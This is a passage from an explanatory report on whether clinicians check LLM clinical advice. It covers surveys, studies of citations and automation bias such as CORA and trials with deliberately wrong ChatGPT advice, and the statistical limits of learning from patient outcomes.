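If both percentages come from the same respondents, at least half of the clinicians say they check outside sources and also feel able to manage without them (77% + 73% − 100% = 50%). The two answers are compatible, but a busy clinician who feels able to manage without a source may well skip it. The 73% also measures confidence rather than ability. To measure ability, researchers would have to give clinicians answers already known to be right or wrong, as in the experiments covered in the next section.

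The 77% is a share of clinicians, and the share of answers checked could be much smaller. If each of those clinicians checked one answer in four, and all clinicians asked equally often, clinicians would check only 19% of all answers.

Employers seem to give little guidance on checking AI suggestions. Only 27% of the doctors and nurses surveyed knew of any published AI policy at their workplace, and 35% of that group knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy of AI output. This suggests that about 9% of clinicians know of any workplace rule on how to check an answer.

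### Why clinicians may check less than they say

Clinicians know they are supposed to verify AI output. In the German study, 14 of the 17 trainees stressed that the decision remains with the doctor, and someone who has just said so would find it awkward to admit copying a dose without looking it up. They may also remember the time they caught an invented reference more clearly than the many times they read an answer without checking it.

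Surveys that ask clinicians whether they verify AI output are harder to interpret because "verify" can mean anything from glancing at a journal's name to reading a paper's methods section. Sermo, a network for physicians, quotes a general practitioner who often uses OpenEvidence and takes an extra step to verify the information "if I am suspicious". That doctor could truthfully report verifying AI output in a survey, even if they accept most answers unchecked.

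The people who agree to interviews may not be typical either. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17. Five of the 15 doctors in the study by Super and colleagues had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so they may have known more than most doctors about how LLMs fail.

Seven German trainees said in interviews that general practitioners are especially tempted to accept an AI answer uncritically, partly because they often have no colleague at hand, and three admitted that AI output had strongly influenced them. Self-reports could miss some checking, because an experienced doctor who rejects an absurd dose at a glance has checked it but might not think to mention it.

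OpenEvidence could help show how large the gap is by counting how often users open the citations in its answers. TechTarget's account of the *JAMA* study includes numbers for users, questions and topics, but not for opened citations. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. One doctor might open a paper and close it after five seconds, while another might check the dose on the drug label in a separate window, which the log would not record. Researchers would also need to record what clinicians did with the advice, as a study of AI alerts in Kenya did.

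### Accepting part of the advice

An earlier study came closer to observing clinicians' decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 intensive care clinicians AI treatment recommendations for real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians had no obvious right answer to compare with the advice, because doctors vary widely in how they treat sepsis and patients can die even after good decisions.

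Clinicians sometimes ignored the AI's recommendation or trusted it, but they often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. Clinicians were generally more confident in the system when it explained its recommendations, but they did not simply follow the specific ones it gave.

The apixaban advice would suit this approach because its four claims can be judged separately. A doctor could agree to anticoagulation and to apixaban, but raise the dose to 5 mg and delay the start until someone finds the cause of the bleed. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" as options could not record that decision accurately.

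A doctor who knows the dosing rule but has never treated a gastrointestinal bleed may correct the dose and leave the date unchanged simply because they don't know how to judge the date. Partial acceptance shows that the doctor thought about the advice, but the parts they accepted may still be wrong.

### The time it takes to read eight sources

Suppose an answer cites eight papers and the consultation lasts 15 minutes. The reading times below are assumptions, and a fast reader would need less:

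| What the doctor reads | Time per paper | Time for eight papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The abstract | 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| The abstract, methods and relevant result | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| The whole paper | 20 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Reading the abstracts alone would use more than half of the consultation. Checking properly whether each paper supports its claim and fits the patient would take 40 minutes per answer, almost as long as three consultations. Active physicians sent OpenEvidence an average of 37.1 questions a month, according to Arab48, so a typical user would need almost 25 hours a month to check the answers this way.

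Clinicians often use these systems to save time. One Dutch doctor told Super and colleagues that she no longer has to search PubMed, because the tool presents suitable research for her. Reading all of that research would take up most of the time she had saved. Emergency physicians are probably under the most pressure. Joel Gordon, a family physician at UW Health, said in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* that they have "just minutes" to get through a huge patient record.

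However, a doctor doesn't need to read every source. In the apixaban answer, the dose would change the prescription, and one paper or the drug label is enough to check it. At five minutes per answer, the 37.1 questions would take about three hours a month, which is far more realistic than 25 hours. But the doctor has to recognise which sentence needs checking, and may miss a wrong one that sounds familiar.

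### Knowledge as the trigger for other checks

The German trainees mentioned guidelines and reference works more often than their own knowledge, so prior knowledge isn't the most commonly reported check in every study. But it may still determine whether the other checks happen. Dreher and colleagues describe comparison with standard sources as a way of dealing with contradictions, and a doctor has to know something about the subject to notice a contradiction. The general practitioner quoted by Sermo also starts with suspicion and then verifies.

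An invented example shows how much this could matter. Surgeons ask an AI system 1,000 questions, 700 of them outside surgery, and it gets 10% wrong both within surgery and outside it. The surgeons suspect 70% of the wrong answers in their own field but only 30% of those outside it, and they look up only the answers they suspect.

| | Within surgery | Outside surgery | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
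| Questions | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that raise suspicion | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Wrong answers that nobody looks up | 9 | 49 | 58 |

In this example, 49 of the 58 unchecked errors fall outside the surgeons' field. A better guideline would not catch any of them, because nobody opens it in those cases. The surgeons would also think they were checking well, since they looked up every answer that seemed wrong.

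Clinicians may check more carefully when they know a subject is outside their expertise. A surgeon might look up every dose of a diabetes drug because she doesn't know what doses are normal. The *JAMA* study gives a small reason to doubt this. TechTarget reports that physicians' questions within their specialty were mostly about evidence, such as studies and guidelines, while their questions outside it were mostly about diseases and medications. This suggests that physicians are more likely to ask for facts than for evidence when a subject is less familiar, though it doesn't show whether they then checked those facts.

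Experience raises a similar problem. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 questions a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. Four of the German trainees thought younger or less experienced doctors were more easily influenced by AI. Recent graduates may know the current guidelines better than their seniors do, but they have seen fewer patients whom the guidelines did not fit.

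Doctors also turn to AI when nobody else is available to check their thinking. One trainee said a hospital doctor can call a senior physician, whereas a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask the AI. A Dutch doctor said he used to send questions to a hospital specialist and wait a couple of days for a reply, but now gets suggestions from the AI immediately. If he no longer sends the question, he also loses the specialist's review. Six of the trainees said they still discuss uncertain cases with colleagues or trainers.

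Recognising a right answer can take less knowledge than producing one, so the problem is less severe for some diagnoses. Another Dutch doctor had a very sick 60-year-old patient and no idea what was wrong with her. An LLM suggested a rare systemic disease, and he looked it up in his guidebook and concluded that the suggestion was right. He could compare the book's description with the patient, and he had already decided to send her to hospital. A doctor who must choose when to restart an anticoagulant has no such description, and may not know enough about the bleed to see that the suggested date needs checking.

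## Whether checking catches wrong advice

Clinicians who describe how they check AI answers usually can't say how many errors they missed, because nobody told them which answers were wrong. To find out, researchers give clinicians questions with known answers, show them AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and record what they decide.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance takes two separate abilities, and a clinician may be good at only one of them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore measured each with its own rate:

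- Adoption of correct advice ("relative AI reliance"): among decisions where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI system was right, the share in which the clinician switched to the system's answer.
- Resistance to incorrect advice ("relative self-reliance"): among decisions where the clinician was right at first and the AI system was wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

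The ideal score is 100% on both adoption and resistance. A clinician who copied every answer would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who ignored every answer would score the reverse. In the apixaban case, advice to give 2.5 mg would test resistance if the doctor had already planned to prescribe 5 mg. Advice to give 5 mg would test adoption if the doctor had planned 2.5 mg.

Most studies report average accuracy instead, which combines the two:

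change in accuracy ≈ a × adoption − b × (1 − resistance)

Here, a is the share of decisions where the clinician is wrong and the AI system is right, and b is the share where the clinician is right and the system is wrong. If the system is much more accurate than the clinician, b is small, so average accuracy can rise even if the clinician accepts nearly all of the system's wrong advice.

To calculate the rates, researchers need a known right answer and a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. There are other ways to score reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that there is little research on how valid they are across fields. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations built on trust and reliance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. That criticism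 is fair when the rates are used to judge a whole product, but resistance does measure how often clinicians who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

### The CORA study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both rates for an AI system that cites its sources. They built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which answers questions about skin disease from retrieved passages. For this experiment, it searched European guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and the LLM Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers.

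The study included 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. Every question had three steps:

1. The physician read the question and chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and rated each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer.
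3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers told the physicians to judge whether the sources supported an answer separately from whether they believed it. They highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a source's reputation couldn't influence the rating. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong. Nobody could skip a rating, so these physicians checked the citations for every answer, probably far more than most doctors have time to do in a clinic.

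The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of them, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted incorrect advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%), so they used CORA's advice selectively.

The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions where CORA was right from those where it was wrong:

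| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (82.6%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. Average accuracy doesn't show this drop because CORA was wrong in only one decision in eight. Even if the physicians had switched to CORA's answer all 48 times that they were right and CORA was wrong, their overall accuracy would have been 78.4%, well above the 70.8% they achieved alone. In a study that reported only average accuracy, that would have looked like a success, although the physicians would never have kept a correct answer when CORA's advice was wrong.

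The same counts also complicate the case for checking, because physicians would have scored 87.5% by copying CORA but scored 82.6% using their own judgement. They avoided 31 of CORA's errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of these, they were wrong from the start and did not adopt CORA's answer. In the other six, they abandoned a right answer that matched CORA's.

### When a citation seemed to support the answer

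Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one cited passage to support CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who found no support for its advice almost always kept their right answer. Those who saw support gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

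The physicians' ratings helped distinguish right advice from wrong. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when it did not. But wrong advice often passed the check. Although every physician rated the citations, the published figures imply that they found at least one supportive citation in half of the decisions where CORA was wrong (46 of 92), compared with about 81% of those where it was right.

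One likely reason is that a passage can cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question, as with the ARISTOTLE paper and the 2.5 mg dose. Based on earlier measurements of citation support, clinicians will probably see many citations that don't support the claim.

Chanda and colleagues blame the display of citations rather than the physicians' judgement of them, but they also write that the physicians did not reliably distinguish a source on the same topic from one that established the answer. The ratings fit the second explanation better, since the physicians examined the passages and still accepted many that accompanied wrong answers. The researchers' argument that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer is slightly too strong, because an exam's answer key may be out of date, and a current guideline could then support an answer scored as wrong.

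### What the CORA study can't separate

The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously. The supportive rating could therefore be a result of being persuaded rather than its cause. Physicians who had guessed correctly in step one might also be more inclined both to find a passage convincing and to change the answer. The researchers can't rule out either explanation because they did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations.

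The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. The 11.8-point gain could have come from the answers alone, or partly from thinking about the question twice. Thinking twice also complicates studies of reading order in second reads.

The resistance estimates are based on 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and from 79% to 100% without one. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is very uncertain. If physicians had resisted the advice in four more of the 23 decisions with a supportive citation, the resistance rate for that group would have been 52% instead of 35%.

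The setting also differed from clinical practice. The researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material (45.5% of the full set). They expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes a question, and asked the physicians not to consult colleagues, textbooks or anything else. Physicians who could consult a reference work might have caught some of the errors that the citations seemed to support.

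### Wrong advice given to trained physicians

A trial in Pakistan avoided one of these weaknesses by assigning wrong advice at random. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources.

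Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unchanged advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
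| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference in reasoning score on the other three would be about 28 points.

About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They had training, enough time to look things up and no obligation to use the advice, but errors in the advice still lowered their scores. Because everyone took the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also compared wrong advice only with correct advice, so it doesn't show how the misled physicians would have scored without any. The researchers couldn't calculate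 resistance to wrong advice because the physicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation.

The general problem is older than LLMs. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an imaging model that the researchers had deliberately biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions reduced accuracy to 61.7%, and that adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system's readings of breast images and found that more detail did not always improve trust or diagnosis. We can infer little about citations from either result, because a doctor can open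 and read a cited paper, while a mark on an image or a confidence score provides much less to check.

### Trust in citations that nobody checks

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations increase trust even when they are irrelevant. They recruited 303 members of the public online. Each participant asked ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Some saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations to pages picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

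People trusted answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones, although random citations increased trust less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the page's address, counted as checking, so this figure overstates how often anyone read a source. When participants did check random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a statistically significant difference). A glance at the address may therefore have been enough to remove the extra trust an irrelevant citation otherwise adds.

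Ding and colleagues measured trust but did not measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer, and their participants were not doctors. People who checked had lower trust, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar association: people who used the underlying evidence relied less on the AI system, while those who used its explanations relied on it more.

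Two other experiments measured what people did with the advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. Explanations with examples also lowered resistance to incorrect advice by 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points compared with no explanation. This matches the pattern in the CORA study, but here the researchers decided who saw examples, so the result is better evidence that the display itself changes behaviour.

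*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect. Written explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow AI advice, and the effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change. Explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance overall but apparently did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

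### More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

A display that reassures clinicians may raise their confidence more than their accuracy. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which estimates a patient's risk from health records. It shows how the risk has changed over time and which factors contributed most, and an LLM adds a written recommendation. Sixteen kidney and obstetric clinicians assessed patients both with and without AICare.

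With AICare, the clinicians were significantly more confident and found the work less demanding. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of them, all in nephrology. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.619). A comparison of eight people could easily miss a real improvement, so the result doesn't show that the added confidence was unjustified.

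The five senior clinicians in that group improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73.3% to 60.0%. Neither change was significant. In screen recordings, the senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the juniors and compared past with current data about four times as often. Such checking may explain the difference by protecting the senior clinicians from the system's errors, but the recordings covered only three juniors, too few for a firm conclusion.

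Doctors also seem to like seeing how an AI system reached its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared versions of an OpenAI model on 315 cases. In 84.1% of cases, they preferred the reasoning of the version with visible searches and other tool use. They were also more willing to adopt that version's answers, but they still sometimes ranked wrong answers highest.

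### Do citations help or replace scrutiny?

The case for citations is that physicians in the CORA study made far more good changes than bad ones, and made most of the good ones when they saw support. They also treated a lack of support as a warning, resisting 23 of the 25 wrong answers that came without it. Removing citations might remove that warning.

However, a citation may persuade a doctor to stop checking. When a wrong answer comes with a plausible source, the doctor has a reason to distrust their own knowledge, which would be their main guide if the answer had no source. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim could be more dangerous than no citation.

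Both effects could be real, in which case the balance would depend on who uses the system. If seeing support caused the whole difference in the CORA study, it would raise adoption of correct advice by 42.9 percentage points and lower resistance to wrong advice by 57.2. Counting all errors as equally serious, seeing support would then help overall only if the physician was wrong and the system right at least 1.33 times as often as the reverse. In the CORA study this happened 3.6 times as often, so seeing support would have helped overall. It would do more harm than good for a specialist who is as accurate as the system, because the two cases would be equally common.

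So far, the evidence that wrong advice misleads trained physicians is much stronger than the evidence that citations make the problem worse. The Pakistani trial randomised the errors, while the CORA result on citations comes from ratings and a small number of decisions. There is also no good evidence yet that the physicians became more accurate because they saw citations rather than because they saw the answer.

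### An experiment that would separate the two effects

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation independently. Physicians would see right and wrong answers accompanied by one of four kinds of evidence:

- a source that genuinely supports the answer;
- a source that only covers the same topic;
- a source that contradicts it;
- no source.

The most informative comparison would be between wrong answers that cite a source on the same topic and wrong answers that cite none. If physicians trust citations instead of checking them, they should resist fewer of the wrong answers that cite a source. If they read sources critically, they should resist both kinds about equally often, and more often when the source contradicts the answer. Another group of physicians could reconsider their answers without AI advice, to measure the effect of a second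 look.

Such a trial would need many more wrong answers than CORA produced naturally. To detect a fall in resistance from 65% to 45%, each group would need roughly 100 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the advice was wrong, even if every decision were independent. Researchers could reach that number by inserting errors, as the Pakistani team did.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that software might help doctors by warning them when its search found little, stating whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. Such a check may not be enough alone, because CORA's physicians had to rate every citation before answering again and still accepted the cited support for half of the wrong advice. Asking doctors which sentence shows that their first answer was wrong might work better, since a passage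 that is only on the right topic usually wouldn't contain one.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a warning. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both based on the average rating from three LLMs of other families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

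This is the most promising of these results, but the errors may have been easier to catch than those in practice. The researchers had inserted them, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The models might well make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, in which case the traffic light could be green for wrong advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

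### The legal assumption

Under its independent review criterion, the FDA treats access to the basis of a recommendation as a reason to leave software outside device regulation. The physicians in the CORA study had that access, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and were free to keep their own answers. In 48 cases, CORA gave a wrong answer that contradicted a physician's right one, and the physicians still gave up the right answer in 17 of them. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

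Letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation may still be better than hiding it, and none of these studies compared the two under the conditions the FDA describes. But a developer could meet the criterion without measuring whether clinicians who review the basis catch errors. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where clinician and system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong. Such figures are probably rare, because a review they cite found that over 95% of 519 studies of LLMs in health care used accuracy as the main measure.

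## Learning from what happens to one patient

The physicians who received wrong advice in experiments were working on questions with known answers. Doctors in a clinic have no answer key, so they tend to judge an AI system's advice by how the patient does. One patient's outcome is usually far too little evidence to show whether the advice was right.

### Late, missing and ambiguous outcomes

Some outcomes come too late. Suppose an AI system advises that a small lung nodule can wait a year for a repeat scan. If the nodule is an early cancer, the doctor will probably not find out until that scan. By then, the doctor may have followed similar advice for many other patients, and the developer may have replaced the model.

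Other outcomes never reach the doctor. Relias Media's *Outcome of Discharged Patients a ‘Concerning Blind Spot’* describes a man whom an emergency department sent home with painkillers and a diagnosis of lumbar strain. The next day, he answered an electronic survey on whether he felt better, the same or worse, and reported that his legs were becoming numb. The department told him to return at once and found an epidural abscess, a pocket of infection beside the spinal cord. Surgeons drained it and he had no lasting nerve damage. If he had gone to another hospital, the first doctor might never have learned that the diagnosis was wrong.

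Even an outcome that the doctor sees promptly may be due to chance. Suppose an AI system advises against a brain scan after a minor head injury because only one such patient in 200 has a bleed. If this patient does have a bleed, the estimate may still have been correct.

A patient's outcome also doesn't show what would have happened without the treatment. Suppose a child with an ear infection takes an antibiotic on an AI system's advice and is well three days later. Most such children recover about as quickly without antibiotics, so the recovery is almost no evidence that this child needed one.

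### A year on apixaban

The apixaban case shows how little one outcome can add. Suppose that the 82-year-old woman's risk of stroke is 5% a year without the drug and 2% with it. Her doctor wants to know whether the drug works this well for her or does nothing. The likelihood ratio measures how far an outcome favours the first possibility over the second. It is the probability of the outcome if the drug works, divided by its probability if the drug does nothing:

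| After one year on the drug | If it works as claimed | If it does nothing | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stroke | 98% | 95% | 0.98 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03 |
| Stroke | 2% | 5% | 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 |

If the doctor initially thought the drug was as likely to work as not, a year without a stroke would raise the probability that it works from 50% to 50.8%. Ten such years would raise it to only about 58%.

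A stroke is stronger evidence, and would lower the probability that the drug works as claimed from 50% to 29%. But even when the drug works as claimed, 2% of patients still have a stroke each year. A doctor who was 95% sure from large trials that the drug works should still be about 88% sure after the stroke.

For a group, the counterfactual is simple to calculate. Of 100 patients like her who take the drug for a year, 95 would have avoided a stroke without it, three avoid one because of it, and two have one despite it, assuming the drug never causes a stroke. So the drug prevented a stroke in only three of the 98 patients who didn't have one, and nobody can tell which three.

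Her outcome would be even less useful for judging the dose. Suppose 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg raises her yearly risk of stroke from 2% to 2.5%. A year without a stroke would then be only 1.005 times as likely on the right dose as on the wrong one. Of the patients on the wrong dose, 97.5% would have no stroke in the first year, and their doctors would probably think the treatment had worked.

### How many patients it takes

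To tell a yearly risk of 5% from one of 2%, researchers need two groups of patients. The usual approximate formula for the number in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the apixaban example:

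n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 585

The study would therefore need about 1,170 patients, all followed for a year. A doctor who saw 20 new patients like this woman each year would need more than 58 years to see that many. Researchers would also have to randomise the patients to avoid confounding.

Smaller differences require far larger groups, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a difference between 2% and 2.5%, the assumed effect of the wrong dose, would take about 13,800 patients in each group. No doctor could discover the dosing error from experience, but any doctor could find it in a minute by checking the two-of-three rule.

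### Testing mainly the patients whom the AI flags

Larger numbers reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help with selective verification. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer. An AI system has a sensitivity of 70%, so it flags 70 of those 100, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags, but only a random 10% of the rest:

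| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, all biopsied | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged, biopsied | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Not flagged, not biopsied | 27 | 729 | 756 |

A hospital that counts only biopsied patients sees 73 cancers, 70 of which the system flagged, so the apparent sensitivity is 70/73, or 96%. It also sees 171 patients without cancer, 81 of whom the system did not flag, so the apparent specificity is 81/171, or 47%. The hospital would conclude that the system misses almost no cancers and raises false alarms for about half of patients without cancer, when it actually misses three cancers in ten and raises few false alarms.

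Weighting can correct both figures. The hospital biopsied one in ten of the unflagged patients, so each biopsy result from that group counts ten times. The three missed cancers become 30 and the 81 correct all-clears become 810. Sensitivity is then 70/100 and specificity 810/900, which are the true values.

Of the 160 flagged patients, 70 have cancer, so a flag is right 44% of the time. This figure needs no correction because the hospital biopsied every flagged patient. Doctors who follow up every flag can therefore learn how much to trust a flag, but they learn nothing about how much to trust the result when a patient isn't flagged.

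### When the correction fails

The weights are right only if the biopsied unflagged patients are typical of all unflagged patients, but doctors rarely choose whom to biopsy at random. Suppose they picked the 84 with the most worrying symptoms and found 15 cancers instead of three. Weighting by ten would turn those 15 into 150, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 70/220, or 32%, though the true figure is still 70%. Records often don't show which symptoms prompted each biopsy. When they do, statisticians can calculate separate weights for patients with and without those symptoms.

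Chance can also make the correction badly wrong, even when the selection is random. In the example, the estimate of missed cancers depends on three people. If the random sample had included only one missed cancer, the corrected sensitivity would have been 88%, and if it had included six, 54%. The sample had about a 4% chance of including none, which would have given a sensitivity of 100%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the reference test. After correction for verification bias, the results varied about as much as those of a study of 100 people who all had the reference test. They also found a published study of a self-collected swab for cervical disease that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% without a confidence interval. One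 missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered that figure to 70%. Correction worked much better in a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, where a few more or fewer missed cases made little difference to the result.

Selective testing can do more harm when developers train an AI system on the tested patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients. Only catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart and image its arteries, shows whether a patient needs a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers therefore trained three models on catheterised patients to predict who would have one of those procedures within ten days. They then tested the models on patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, comparing the predictions with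 deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days.

The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, where those with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer serious events.

This is probably because doctors seldom catheterise a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs are thus unusually likely to be ill. A model given only the ECG can learn that a normal tracing is a sign of disease, which is false for everyone else.

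The outcomes in the two groups differed, and a serious heart event can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. But these differences are unlikely to explain the reversal, because a model trained to detect completely blocked arteries, which often leave clear marks on an ECG, scored 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same outcome. In a simulation, weighting patients by their ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Weighting restored useful predictions when Schubert and colleagues used each patient's true chance of being tested, which also reflected information that had influenced the doctors but was not given to the model. Real hospitals seldom have a complete record of that information.

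### What doctors hear about their own diagnoses

Many doctors don't regularly hear about their patients' outcomes, and could learn more from them if they did. An emergency doctor may treat a patient for two hours and never hear of them again. The title of a 2009 paper by Lavoie, Plint and colleagues, *I never hear what happens, even if they die*, conveys the frustration this causes. Cifra, Patel and colleagues (2026) noted that there is no standard process for telling emergency doctors what happened to the children they sent to intensive care. In a German survey of ambulance staff, *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback in Germany’s emergency*, 95.4% said they would use an official way to learn the hospital's diagnosis if they had one.

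Without feedback, most clinicians assume their diagnosis was correct, according to an article by Graber and Berner cited in the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Feedback, on the Learning Curve to Improved Diagnosis*. Their confidence can then reduce feedback further. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* cites research linking overconfidence to fewer requests for diagnostic tests, and a doctor who orders fewer tests has fewer chances to discover a mistake.

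Some doctors look up what happened to their former patients. Butler, Taft and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 emergency clinicians in Utah for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*. One called this practice "chart stalking", and another said they often get no feedback unless a patient "bounces back", meaning that treatment fails and the patient returns. This verification is selective because doctors choose which patients to track. In a survey reported in *Enabling patient tracking for physicians out of the feedback loop*, doctors' reasons for tracking patients included an unusual or complex case (98%), an uncertain diagnosis (89%) and concern about a possible error (48%). A doctor who is confident but wrong about a patient who seems ordinary has none of these reasons to follow up, and wrong AI advice that sounds familiar could easily lead to such a mistake.

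Hospitals can send doctors the information instead. *The use of outcome feedback by emergency medicine physicians* describes reports that tell emergency doctors which of their patients came back. Of the 40 doctors who answered a survey about the reports, 83% said they frequently reviewed them and 57% said the reports changed how they practised. However, 41 of the 81 doctors invited did not answer, and a list of returning patients leaves out those who went elsewhere.

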